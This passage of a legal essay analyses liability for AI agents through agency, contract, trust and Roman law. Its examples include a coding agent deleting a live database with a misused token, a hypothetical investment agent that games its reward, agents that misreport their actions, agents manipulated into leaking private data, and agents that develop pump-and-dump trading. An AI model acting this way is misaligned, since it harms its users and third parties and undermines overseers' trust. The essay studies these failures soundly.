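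Control also creates a problem for downloadable models. Ramakrishnan argues that a model no longer acts on the developer's behalf once a user runs it on their own computer. He compares the developer to a charity that gives a young man job training and is not vicariously liable for what he later does at work for someone else. A developer could therefore avoid vicarious liability by letting people download its model, while a competitor that kept its model on its own servers, where it could monitor and correct it, could still be liable. A person harmed by the downloaded model would have to show that the developer had been careless in training or releasing it.

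## A coding agent that deleted a company's database: agency law and the principal-agent problem

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS used the agent through Cursor, a coding product that ran it on an Anthropic model. The developer, deployer and user were therefore different companies, whereas one company held all three roles in the attack on Hugging Face and the false tip to the police. The loss also spread to businesses that had never dealt with an AI company. Agency law fits this case less well than it may seem to, because many of its rules protect outsiders who deal with a principal's agent, and here the principal was the victim.

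### What happened at PocketOS

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system for testing changes. When it came across a login credential that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held PocketOS's live data. The agent used an access token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains and that was stored in an unrelated file. Nobody had asked for the deletion, which took nine seconds.

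On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the company later recovered all the data. Crane complains that every token gave full access and that Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere. But he concedes that Railway's process did not make the right token obvious. He also concedes that deletions ordered through Railway's programming interface took effect immediately, while those ordered from its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway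 has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions ordered through the programming interface.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent generated text listing the safety rules it had broken and stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of an action whether or not it matches the cause. If the explanation is accurate, the incident was partly a mistake, because the agent lacked the information that the volume held live data. The agent still pursued its goal by unintended means, since PocketOS did not want it to delete anything or use a token meant for another job.

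| Party | Role | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trained the model | How the model responds to an obstacle |
| Cursor | Built the coding agent around the model | The agent's standing instructions and the commands it could run unapproved |
| PocketOS | Deployed the agent and set its task | Which files and credentials the agent could reach |
| Railway | Hosted the database | Whether a deletion took effect at once |
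| Rental businesses | Ran their bookings on PocketOS's software | Whether they kept copies of their own |
| People renting cars | Made the bookings | Nothing |

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the question of the model's responsibility for a later post. PocketOS contacted lawyers, but after the data was restored, it began working with Railway on Railway's tools, Tom's Hardware reported.

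### Did the agent have authority?

Authority mainly determines whether a principal must honour a transaction that a legal agent made, while the scope of employment matters for torts. Because software cannot agree to act for anyone, the rules on authority apply to the PocketOS agent only by analogy, as if it were a human contractor.

An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. This includes implied authority, since no principal can spell out every step. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who is told at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier, although two others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to do this, because the employer stressed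 the urgency and did not mention the price. By contrast, a contractor doing routine work in a staging environment could not reasonably believe that the job included deleting a storage volume, especially if the project's written rules warned against destructive commands.

Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of the principal's words or conduct. A shop that puts a clerk behind the till may have to honour a discount the clerk offers, even if the manager had privately forbidden discounts. In the PocketOS case the outsider was Railway, which received an instruction with a valid PocketOS token and carried it out. If PocketOS sued, Railway could argue that a customer who creates a token with full access is telling Railway to obey whoever presents it. PocketOS would reply that nobody could reasonably treat a token made for domain names as permission to erase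 a company's data. That reply is weaker if Railway could not tell why PocketOS made the token. PocketOS would do better to argue that Railway designed its tokens and deletions carelessly, since that claim concerns Railway's own conduct and does not depend on authority.

A principal ratifies an unauthorised act by approving it after learning the important facts. The act then counts as if the principal had authorised it from the start. A principal can also show approval through conduct, such as keeping the benefit of a deal. Sebastian Heyneman, whose AI agent agreed to a sponsorship at Davos, would probably have ratified the agreement if he had read its terms and then accepted its benefits. PocketOS did not ratify the deletion, since Crane complained to Railway within ten minutes.

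### Whose agent was it?

PocketOS is the best candidate for principal, because it set the task and could have stopped the work. A principal can normally recover its loss from an agent who exceeded their authority, but this remedy is worthless when the agent is software.

PocketOS might get further by treating Cursor as its agent and the model as a subagent, someone an agent appoints to help with the principal's work. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, under which the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for a subagent's conduct. By analogy, Cursor would be responsible to PocketOS for what the model did. Cursor could object that it supplied a tool and never agreed to act on PocketOS's behalf. A court would probably accept this, because companies that sell software rarely promise to act for the buyer.

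Kolt also warns against applying agency law naively. A principal's liability for an agent's torts depends partly on how much control the principal has, so a company could reduce its liability by controlling its AI agents less.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A company is much easier to hold liable when its software misleads a member of the public. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website correctly stated that the airline gave no such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

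In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

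The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, not agency law. It found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Apparent authority would probably have led to a similar result, because an airline that invites customers to ask a chatbot questions leads them to believe it stands behind the answers. Under either rule, the customer could claim against the deployer without knowing who built the chatbot or why it gave the wrong answer. Air Canada could then have tried to recover the money from its supplier, if their contract allowed it.

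The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the chatbot made a false statement rather than pursuing an aim of its own. But the tribunal's reasoning would help the rental businesses. They paid PocketOS for a working booking system, and PocketOS could hardly argue that its coding agent was a separate entity. Desai and Riedl consider Air Canada's argument predictable and fear that more companies will try to limit their liability this way if courts start treating software as an independent agent.

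### Contract terms and pure economic loss

PocketOS could therefore owe money to its customers and want to recover it from the companies that supplied the agent. Its claim against Cursor would start from their contract. Software suppliers usually disclaim any promise that their product will work perfectly, and often cap what they must pay if it fails. Suppose PocketOS had paid Cursor $2,400 over a year and lost $100,000, and the contract capped Cursor's liability at one year's fees. Even if PocketOS proved that Cursor had been careless, it would recover $2,400 and bear the other $97,600.

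Under section 1668 of California's Civil Code, a company cannot use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a company cannot cap the damages for wilful injury either. But businesses can generally limit their liability to each other for ordinary negligence.

PocketOS might therefore try to prove fraud. Crane points out that Cursor's documentation advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from altering or destroying live systems. Crane adds that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict what agents could do. If Cursor knew that its guardrails often failed and advertised them anyway, PocketOS could argue that the cap does not apply. But Cursor promised only that the guardrails "can" stop such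 commands, and a public acknowledgement of a bug is poor evidence of concealment.

A claim against Anthropic faces a different obstacle. PocketOS seems to have obtained the model through Cursor, so it may have had no contract with Anthropic. If so, it would have to sue in tort, probably for negligence, and the rule against recovering pure economic loss could defeat its claim, as it could Hugging Face's. One reason for the rule is that financial losses spread much further than physical ones. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the company chartering the ship lost the use of it for two weeks. The US Supreme Court refused to make the dock compensate the charterer, whose only connection to the ship was a contract with its owner. Another reason is that businesses can decide by contract who will bear such losses.

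PocketOS could try to avoid the rule by arguing that the agent destroyed its property. Courts disagree about whether losing data counts as property damage. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that a company whose computers lost their programming in a power cut had suffered physical damage. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property. Both cases were about the wording of insurance policies, so neither settles the question for negligence. Railway's recovery of the data further weakens the argument, because most of the remaining loss is the cost of several days of disruption.

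The rental businesses are in much the same position as the charterer, since they depended on a database that belonged to someone else. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court similarly held that local businesses could not recover from the gas company the income they lost when a months-long leak drove residents away. The court allows exceptions where the defendant's work was meant to affect the claimant. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant at an airport could sue a contractor for finishing a renovation late, although the airport's owner had hired the contractor. This exception would be unlikely to help the rental businesses, because Anthropic did not supply its model with any particular rental business in mind.

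The legal outcome could be different if the same kind of accident injured someone. If a coding agent deleted a hospital's drug records and a patient received the wrong dose, the economic loss rule would not apply, and no contract between the hospital and its suppliers could remove the patient's claim. When the harm is only financial, the deployer will often bear most of it. Liability then gives developers little reason to be careful, and prevention depends heavily on how well the deployer can control the agent.

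### Why delegation goes wrong

Economists attribute the principal-agent problem mainly to what the principal cannot see. Before the work begins, the agent knows things the principal doesn't, such as how competent a job applicant is. This is called hidden information. Once the work is under way, the agent can also do things the principal cannot observe, which is called hidden action. Instructions are also incomplete, because nobody can anticipate everything that might happen.

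PocketOS had all of these problems. Crane had chosen what was then Anthropic's flagship model and written safety rules for the project, but could not find out in advance what the agent would do about a mismatched credential. The agent acted within seconds, while nobody was watching. No one had thought to write a rule against using a domain-management token to delete a storage volume.

With a human programmer, an employer can deal with hidden action through pay. Suppose that before running a risky command, the programmer can check which database it will affect. The check takes effort that the programmer values at $50, and it lowers the chance of a disaster from 3% to 1%. The employer cannot see whether the programmer checks, but can see whether a disaster happens. If the employer offers a bonus B for avoiding one, checking raises the programmer's chance of getting the bonus by 2 percentage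 points. A programmer who cares only about money will check if

0.02 × B ≥ $50

so the bonus must be at least $2,500. Alternatively, the employer could inspect one job in ten and fine the programmer $500 for each missed check. The expected fine is then 10% of $500, which again equals the $50 cost of checking.

### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

Kolt finds that the standard remedies for agency problems, such as bonuses, inspections and fines, are each weaker for AI agents. An AI agent does not value money unless somebody has trained it to, so a bonus gives it no reason to be more careful. Training it to care about its own wealth would be worse, because its interests would then conflict with its user's. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. They are meant to correct bad motives, such as those of a chief executive who enriches themselves at the shareholders' expense,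 but an AI agent may be unable to do the task well. For example, when Anthropic let an agent run a small shop, the agent turned down good offers and sold goods at a loss.

Kolt's argument applies better to deployers than to developers. PocketOS could not offer its coding agent any incentive, but Anthropic could penalize the model during training for running destructive commands that nobody requested. Developers still face a version of the employer's difficulty in reward hacking, where a model learns to earn reward without doing what the developer intended.

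Monitoring is harder with AI agents because they work at a speed and scale that people cannot follow. A supervisor had nine seconds to notice the PocketOS deletion. Some results are hard to judge even afterwards, such as how well an agent ran an online shop. A company could have a person approve every step, but that would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. Developers are therefore exploring ways to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, but the monitors can fail in similar ways, and people may come to trust them too much.

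Desai and Riedl are more optimistic, because software can be made to keep records in a way that human employees cannot. Kolt accepts that AI agents can log their actions in detail, but notes that the reasoning an agent writes down may not reflect how it reached its decision. Logs are thus more useful for proving what an agent did than for explaining why, though proof of what it did may be enough for a claim over poor safeguards.

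Enforcement means imposing consequences after something has gone wrong, such as dismissal, a fine or a damaged reputation. None of these deters a system that has no stake in its job, money or reputation. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on another coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. A human employee's apology may be a sign that they fear for their job or will be more careful, but the agent's apology is not evidence of either. The user can stop using the agent, which resembles dismissal, but this can be costly for a business that depends on it. It also doesn't stop the same model from working for other customers.

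Penalties can still influence the companies behind the agent. Kolt would allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. These criteria often favour holding the developer liable, since it has the safety test results and can change the design. In the PocketOS case they implicate several parties, including Railway, which could have prevented the loss most easily by delaying the deletion, as it now does. Kolt also doubts whether liability should depend on foreseeability, as it does in agency law, because an AI agent's behaviour is so hard to predict.

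### Alignment as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares the developer's problem with an old one in contract law. A contract cannot cover every event, because the parties cannot foresee them all, writing more terms costs money, and a court may be unable to verify some of what the parties care about. The reward a developer sets for an AI system is incomplete for similar reasons.

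Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Somebody later puts a vase in its path. The reward includes no penalty for breaking the vase, so the robot takes the shortest route and knocks it over. A human worker with an equally brief contract would walk around the vase, because the worker understands what the employer would want and knows that courts and colleagues would infer an obligation not to smash things. Desai and Riedl quote the pair as saying that human contracting rests on "substantial amounts of external structure", including law and culture. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that developers need to build systems that can use this structure to fill the gaps in the systems' objectives.

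The comparison helps to answer a defence that Cursor or Anthropic might raise, that PocketOS had never specifically forbidden the agent to use the token. Employers do not have to tell contractors not to destroy the business, and a careful developer should expect users to leave such things unsaid. The comparison is less helpful when the contract itself is in dispute, because courts supply missing terms only where the parties have left a gap, and software companies usually write their disclaimers to leave none.

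### A binding rule or a design guide

A court that used agency law as a binding rule would decide who pays by asking whether the software had authority and who its principal was. Desai and Riedl think this is a mistake, because software cannot consent to a relationship or fear a penalty. They instead use agency law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for engineering that would achieve them. Kolt does not apply agency law directly to AI agents either. Desai and Riedl argue that Kolt's remedies are too general for engineers to build, and that Kolt concentrates on harm to principals and neglects the outsiders agents deal with.

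Many of Desai and Riedl's solutions depend on application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which one program sends requests to another. An agent that wants to buy something or delete a file usually has to go through another company's API, and that company can demand identification or refuse the request. This turns a limit on the agent's authority into a technical limit on what it can do. Similarly, the agent's duty to keep its principal informed becomes a requirement to produce records and explanations. Outsiders need to know whom they are dealing with, so the agent should disclose that it is acting for a user. Desai and Riedl mention a March 2026 court order that temporarily stopped the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon's site while concealing what the agent was.

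The PocketOS incident is evidence both for and against this approach. Desai and Riedl regard APIs and the credentials they require as a strong barrier to rogue agents, but the agent at PocketOS had found a valid credential, and Railway's API carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. Railway's remedy, however, was the kind they recommend. Its 48-hour delay protects customers from any agent, whatever its aim, and no one had to retrain the model.

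A design guide can affect liability because once narrow permissions and delayed deletions are customary, a company that omits them will find it harder to show that it took reasonable care. To recover damages, PocketOS would still have to overcome the contract terms and the rule on economic loss.

### Building obedience to the law into the system

If the threat of punishment does not deter an AI agent, a developer could instead train it to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. The paper is mainly concerned with agents that are perfectly loyal to criminal users, which it calls "AI henchmen". Human subordinates sometimes refuse illegal orders because they fear prison or have a conscience, and an employer who replaced them with obedient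 software would remove that check. LawAI, where some of the paper's authors work, wants AI agents to have legal duties because a system can only be designed to follow laws that apply to what it does.

The main objection is that the proposal assumes a solution to the problem it is meant to address, since nobody yet knows how to make a model follow a rule reliably. The PocketOS agent deleted the database despite a written rule against destructive commands, and a developer that cannot make its model obey one such rule is unlikely to make it obey all of criminal law. Laws are also vaguer than most instructions. Kolt quotes Gervais and Nay's concession that teaching AI agents about law will never settle the highly ambiguous cases that need a human court.

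Supporters can reply that the law is at least a better target than a single user's wishes, because it is public, legislatures can amend it, and courts have spent centuries interpreting it. Imperfect obedience to the law may also be worth having. A model that refused nine out of ten illegal orders would still be less useful to someone trying to break the law than one that refused none, and a regulator could test for this before a government or company deployed the agent.

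If the agent had mistaken PocketOS's database volume for a disposable test copy, it could have deleted three months of bookings without violating any criminal statute. A company may lawfully delete its own data, and the agent was using the company's own token. It most plausibly failed to meet the duty to take reasonable care, which is among the hardest laws for a developer to turn into a rule that a machine can follow.

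## An AI agent that manages other people's money: trusteeship and separate funds

Suppose a retired dentist leaves $2 million in trust for two young grandchildren and names their aunt as trustee. The aunt knows little about investing, so she subscribes to an AI agent that manages the trust's money. Its developer trained it on practice portfolios and rewarded steady growth in their reported value. The agent learned to favour assets whose reported value seldom falls, whether or not they are good investments. It moves 60% of the money into private funds that estimate their own value once a quarter. The reports look excellent for three years. Then the funds cut their estimates, and the trust is worth $1.7 million. An ordinary mix of shares and bonds would have grown to $2.3 million, so the children are $600,000 worse off.

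Like PocketOS, the children have suffered a purely financial loss, which negligence law rarely compensates. Trust law may help them more, because it protects people whose money someone else controls.

### What the aunt owes the children

In a trust, one person (the trustee) legally owns property but must manage it for others (the beneficiaries). For example, an aunt who holds investments as trustee may not spend the money on herself, and her own creditors cannot take it if she goes bankrupt.

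A trustee has a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act loyally and carefully for another person's benefit. The loyalty rule is very strict. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The English court made him hand over the lease and the profits, even though the child could not have obtained the renewal. The child did not have to prove carelessness, dishonesty or loss.

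The duty of prudence is closer to a negligence standard. In *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830), a Massachusetts court refused to make trustees repay a loss on shares, because they had managed the money as sensible people manage their own. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, which nearly every American state has adopted in some form, requires trustees to consider the portfolio as a whole and normally to spread the risk. Courts judge a trustee's decisions by what the trustee knew at the time, so a loss alone does not prove a breach.

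Trustees once had to make investment decisions themselves. The 1994 Act lets them delegate if they take reasonable care in choosing the agent, setting its terms and reviewing its work. A trustee who does all this is not liable for the agent's decisions. The English case *Speight v Gaunt* (1883) had a similar result. A trustee gave £15,000 to a broker, who stole it. The trustee was not liable for the loss because he had used the broker as a prudent businessman would.

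A careful aunt would therefore have limited how much of the trust the agent could put into assets that are hard to sell, regularly checked what it had bought, and asked how the developer had tested it. She could not have spotted the problem from the returns, because the agent had learned to make them look good, but she could have seen from a list of the holdings that more than half the money was in funds that set their own prices. If she looked only at the returns, she probably breached her duty.

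The Act is written for an agent that can owe the trust a duty and answer to a court, which software cannot do. If the aunt had hired an investment firm that used the system, the firm would be the agent. Because she ran the software herself, a court might decide that she delegated nothing and made every trade herself, using the software as a tool. She would then lose the Act's protection for trustees who delegate carefully, though the children would still have to show that she had invested imprudently.

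### What the children can recover

A court can order a trustee who commits a breach to restore the trust to the value it would have had without the breach, or to give up any profit from the breach if that is larger. The aunt made no profit, so she would owe $600,000. The court could also remove her as trustee. If trust property has gone to someone who was not entitled to it, the beneficiaries can often recover it, though not from someone who bought it in good faith.

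The aunt may not have $600,000. The terms of many family trusts also excuse the trustee for honest mistakes, and courts generally enforce them unless the trustee acted in bad faith or with reckless indifference. The children would then look for another defendant. An investment firm that had agreed to manage the money would owe the trust reasonable care. The rule against recovering pure economic loss would be much less of an obstacle, because the firm took on the job of protecting the trust's finances. A developer that only sold the software could argue that it never agreed to manage the money.

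The strict rule on loyalty does not help the children either. The agent put smooth reports ahead of their interest, but the aunt had no competing interest. When the trustee is human, an unintended aim in the software falls under the duty of prudence, so the children must prove that the aunt was careless.

### The system as trustee

The strict rule would apply if the system were itself the trustee, because the system put another goal ahead of the children's interest. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that current systems cannot take on such a role. They write about American agency law, but the duties they examine (loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience) closely resemble a trustee's.

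They argue that loyalty fails first because the companies that train, host and adapt a system all influence what it does. They cite an experiment with 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents when their instructions favoured the sponsor. Outsiders can also get a system to act for them, because it processes everything it reads in the same way and cannot reliably tell its user from a stranger. In one test, agents disclosed 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and other private data after someone with no right to them said the request was urgent. The manager of a private fund could exploit the same weakness by hiding instructions to the children's agent in a prospectus.

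A trustee must also keep beneficiaries informed. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that told a researcher it had deleted some names when it had removed them from only one file. The names remained in its current session, and the agent did not distinguish that file from the rest of its memory. Agents also predict their own costs poorly. One model used up to 30 times as much computing in one run as in another run of the same programming task.

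On the duty of care, the paper reports that 14 leading agents became more accurate over 18 months without a matching gain in reliability, and that one agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. It adds that there is no profession of AI agents to set a standard of competence. The lack of a profession is a weaker objection for investing, because a court could compare the agent's portfolio with what a prudent human trustee would have bought.

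Obedience requires an agent to follow lawful instructions and refuse unlawful ones, and systems often fail at both. But Cheong and colleagues also warn that a system with undivided loyalty to its user could become an "AI henchman" that ignores its developer's safety rules. Trust law partly resolves this worry. A human trustee owes the beneficiaries undivided loyalty but still may not commit crimes for them. Loyalty is therefore compatible with a safety rule that forbids fraud, but not with a hidden preference for the developer's business partners.

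Their last argument is the familiar one that penalties cannot deter a system with nothing to lose. Arbel and colleagues start from the same fact but argue that an agent would have a reason to avoid liability if it controlled assets that a court could take. They reason that capable agents already adjust to costs and obstacles, and that almost any goal requires money and computing power.

The children's agent shows a difficulty with this reply. A system that aims to produce smooth reports and keep its assets has a reason to invest better, but also a reason to conceal losses. Liability would improve its conduct only if someone were likely to discover the breach.

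Better engineering may remove some of these failures, and Cheong and colleagues accept that their evidence could look different within a year. But better engineering would not remove the legal obstacle. A trustee has to hold property and make agreements, and *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier draft of their paper, points out that AI systems can do neither. If the dentist had named the software as trustee, a court would have appointed a person or a trust company instead, because a trust does not normally fail for lack of a trustee.

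### The developer as trustee

The draft concludes that the company providing an AI agent is the only plausible legal agent and should take full responsibility for what the system does. Some scholars had already proposed something similar for technology companies in general, an idea Cheong and colleagues trace to Jack Balkin. He argued in 2015 that companies holding large amounts of personal data should be treated as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of a financial adviser.

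A trust needs identifiable property, and the agent's developer holds none of the children's property. Their investments belong to the aunt as trustee and are held in an account at a bank or broker. The developer may hold their data, but misuse of data did not cause the harm. "Fiduciary" therefore describes the developer better than "trustee", since lawyers and company directors owe fiduciary duties without owning what they manage.

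It is also unclear who the beneficiaries would be. The aunt is the developer's customer, but two children the developer has never heard of have the most at stake. Kolt suggests that a loyal AI agent should seek its user's consent where appropriate, and in trust law informed consent can excuse a conflict of interest. But the children are too young to consent, and the aunt cannot simply waive their rights.

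A developer that owed loyalty to every customer would often owe it to customers with competing interests. Suppose a thousand family trusts use the same agent, and it finds a good investment with room for only ten of them. An adviser with a few clients can divide such opportunities under a rule the clients have accepted. A developer with millions of users would need a rule for every kind of conflict. Critics of Balkin's idea made a similar point about online platforms, which serve many users with conflicting interests. The developer's directors also owe duties to the company and its shareholders.

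A duty of loyalty would still be useful against hidden commercial motives. If the developer had taken commissions from the private funds, the children could demand the commissions without proving that the investments were bad. Cheong and colleagues want systems to record each time a provider's rules or incentives override the user's goals, which could expose the commissions. Such a record would probably not have revealed the preference for smooth reports, because nobody had written that preference down. The developer neither knew about the preference nor gained from it, so the claim would again depend on how carefully the developer trained and tested the system.

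Trust law fits injured strangers even less well. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, observe that computer scientists have paid too little attention both to loyalty and to the third parties who deal with an agent. Loyalty to a beneficiary can conflict with the interests of those third parties. Arbel and colleagues mention research in which trading agents developed "pump-and-dump" strategies, which drive up a share's price and then sell to latecomers, without being asked to. If the children's agent did the same, it would serve their financial interest at the expense of the buyers. The buyers are not beneficiaries, so they could not sue for disloyalty. If they could establish a tort, many states would let them collect from the trust's assets, so the children might pay for what the agent did.

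Making the whole public the beneficiary would not solve this, because the developer would then owe loyalty to both the children and the buyers, and a duty of loyalty does not determine whose interest should prevail. Negligence law already has a method for weighing one person's benefit against another's risk.

Developers would probably also disclaim any such role. Cheong and colleagues recommend that developers state plainly that their products are not fiduciaries, so that customers do not expect protection they lack. The statement would protect the developer but make the aunt's position worse, because a trustee who had read it and still gave the agent full discretion would find it harder to argue that she had been careful.

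### The Roman peculium

A different approach is to set money aside to pay for what the system does. Writers who propose this often cite the *peculium*, a part of the Roman law of slavery. Roman law treated enslaved people as property, and the technology lawyer Andrew Katz writes in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (SCL, 2008) that owners in the early Empire had at least theoretical power of life and death over them. Owners also used enslaved people as shopkeepers, bankers and estate managers. The law had to make those businesses work, and it did so mainly for the benefit of owners and their trading partners.

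The Roman peculium was a fund that an enslaved person managed almost as their own, though it legally belonged to the owner. Some enslaved people bought their freedom with it. At first, a merchant who traded with an enslaved manager could not enforce the contract against anyone, which discouraged trade. Magistrates then allowed the merchant to sue the owner for up to the value of the fund.

In *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, Heine and Quintavalla (2023) warn against treating the peculium as the whole Roman solution. The magistrates created six remedies over time, and the owner's liability depended largely on what the owner had authorised.

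| What the owner had done | What the owner owed the other party |
|---|---|
| Ordered or later approved a particular deal | The whole debt |
| Put the enslaved person in charge of a ship | The whole debt, for dealings within that appointment |
| Put the enslaved person in charge of a shop or other business | The whole debt, for dealings within that appointment |
| Allowed independent trading with a peculium | Up to the value of the peculium |
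| Benefited from a deal without having authorised it | Up to the benefit received |
| Knew of trading with the peculium's stock, and had claims on it too | A proportionate share of that stock, with no priority for the owner |

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) likewise contrasts full liability for ordered acts with liability capped at the fund. A company that sells an agent specifically to manage family trusts resembles the owner who appointed a manager more than the owner who allowed some independent trading. The Roman comparison could therefore support unlimited liability for the agent's ordinary work. Heine and Quintavalla suggest that liability for conduct outside the authorised tasks might move from the system's owner to its producer or programmer. That would help the children if the developer had money.

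Apart from its origins, the comparison has a serious weakness. Heine and Quintavalla acknowledge that enslaved people could think and feel as any human being can, and do not offer Roman law as a blueprint. Cursi (2026), a professor of Roman law, rejects the comparison altogether in *IA*. She explains that an owner was answerable because of his power over everyone in the household, including his free sons, and not because an enslaved person was an intermediate kind of being. For a wrong such as theft or damage, the owner was liable only if the enslaved person had acted intentionally or carelessly. Roman courts could apply that test because the wrongdoer was human. A court applying it to software would face the same problem that obstructs vicarious liability today, which is that the software has committed no wrong for which someone else could be held liable.

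The peculium also covered contract claims but not claims for wrongs, so using such a fund to compensate strangers for harm is a modern idea. If an enslaved person injured someone, the owner could either pay compensation or hand the enslaved person over to the victim. This capped the owner's loss at the enslaved person's value, however serious the injury. Katz wonders whether a person harmed by a robot might similarly take ownership of it. This would achieve little for software, since a developer can hand over a copy and keep the original.

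### A fund for the system's acts

Katz proposed a public register of software agents in 2008. Each entry would list the agent's owner, the size of its fund and any claims that might already be payable from the fund. Owners who registered would be liable only up to the amount in the fund, except in cases such as fraud or dangerous goods that caused death or injury. Owners who did not register would normally be strictly liable for everything. A bank or insurer would guarantee the fund, at first in return for a deposit of the full amount and later for a fee based on the agent's record. Izumo discusses a similar proposal by Ugo Pagallo for a "digital peculium", which would give advanced robots a fund without making them legal persons.

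A fund helps an injured stranger because money is already set aside to pay claims. If the rules allow payment without proof of fault, the stranger also does not need to find out why the system acted as it did. How much the stranger can recover depends on the size of the fund and on whether it limits liability.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, and its developer sets aside $1 million to cover it. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, but the fund can pay only $1 million if the loss occurs, so its expected payment is $10,000 a year. Victims bear the other $40,000, or 80% of the expected loss. Making the accident rarer does not change that percentage, because the fund still covers only one-fifth of the loss when it happens.

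A cap also weakens the developer's reason to be careful. If better testing costs $30,000 a year and prevents $50,000 of expected harm, it is worth the cost. But a developer that can never lose more than the fund saves only $10,000 by testing, so it has a financial reason not to test. Insurance could raise the amount available, and a loss larger than all the developer's assets raises further problems, but the legal cap creates a shortfall even when the developer has enough money to cover the loss.

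The fund would work better as a minimum. Victims could collect the first $1 million without proving fault and sue the developer in negligence for the other $4 million. A careless developer would then face the full loss, and victims would still receive $1 million if the developer had been careful.

Somebody also has to keep the developer from taking the money back. Katz notes that the peculium belonged to the owner and asks what stopped the owner from withdrawing it before a creditor won judgment. Under modern law, a trust can prevent this. The developer could transfer the $1 million to an independent trustee, with the people its system injures as beneficiaries. The property would be identifiable, the trustee would be a human or a company, and the trust would protect strangers without relying on the AI system's loyalty.

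### Which system acted?

If each AI agent needs its own fund, the law must define what counts as one agent. Suppose the children's agent launches ten copies of itself to research investments. One copy asks another company's model for a valuation, and a second copy places the order and then shuts down. A court could count one agent, eleven or twelve, and the count would determine how much money was available.

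Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI system's act to a responsible human or company, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting agent with a coherent set of goals so that a penalty reaches whatever made the decision. They illustrate thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. If each twin is equally happy when either succeeds, the law has to punish both. AI systems are harder to identify than twins because copies may share a goal or compete, a system may change piece by piece, and two systems that behave alike may have different goals.

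Thin identity is usually enough for compensation. The children need to know which company supplied the agent and who ran it, but not whether its ten copies count as one agent or ten. Thick identity matters if the law is meant to deter the system itself.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a corporation run by AI systems, to solve both problems. Each A-corp would have an identifiable human owner and a secure digital key, and a public registry would let others check its credentials. The AI system in charge could give its helpers narrower permissions, for example to research funds but not buy them, or to spend no more than $100. Whatever any system did with the A-corp's credentials would legally be the A-corp's act, so a court would not have to count copies of the system, and the A-corp could not argue that a helper had exceeded its role.

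The authors expect thick identity to emerge without anyone defining it. Because the A-corp pays for every mistake from its own property, the system in charge should share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly will lose their money and disappear. This may improve the survivors, but an A-corp that has run out of money cannot fully compensate the people it has harmed.

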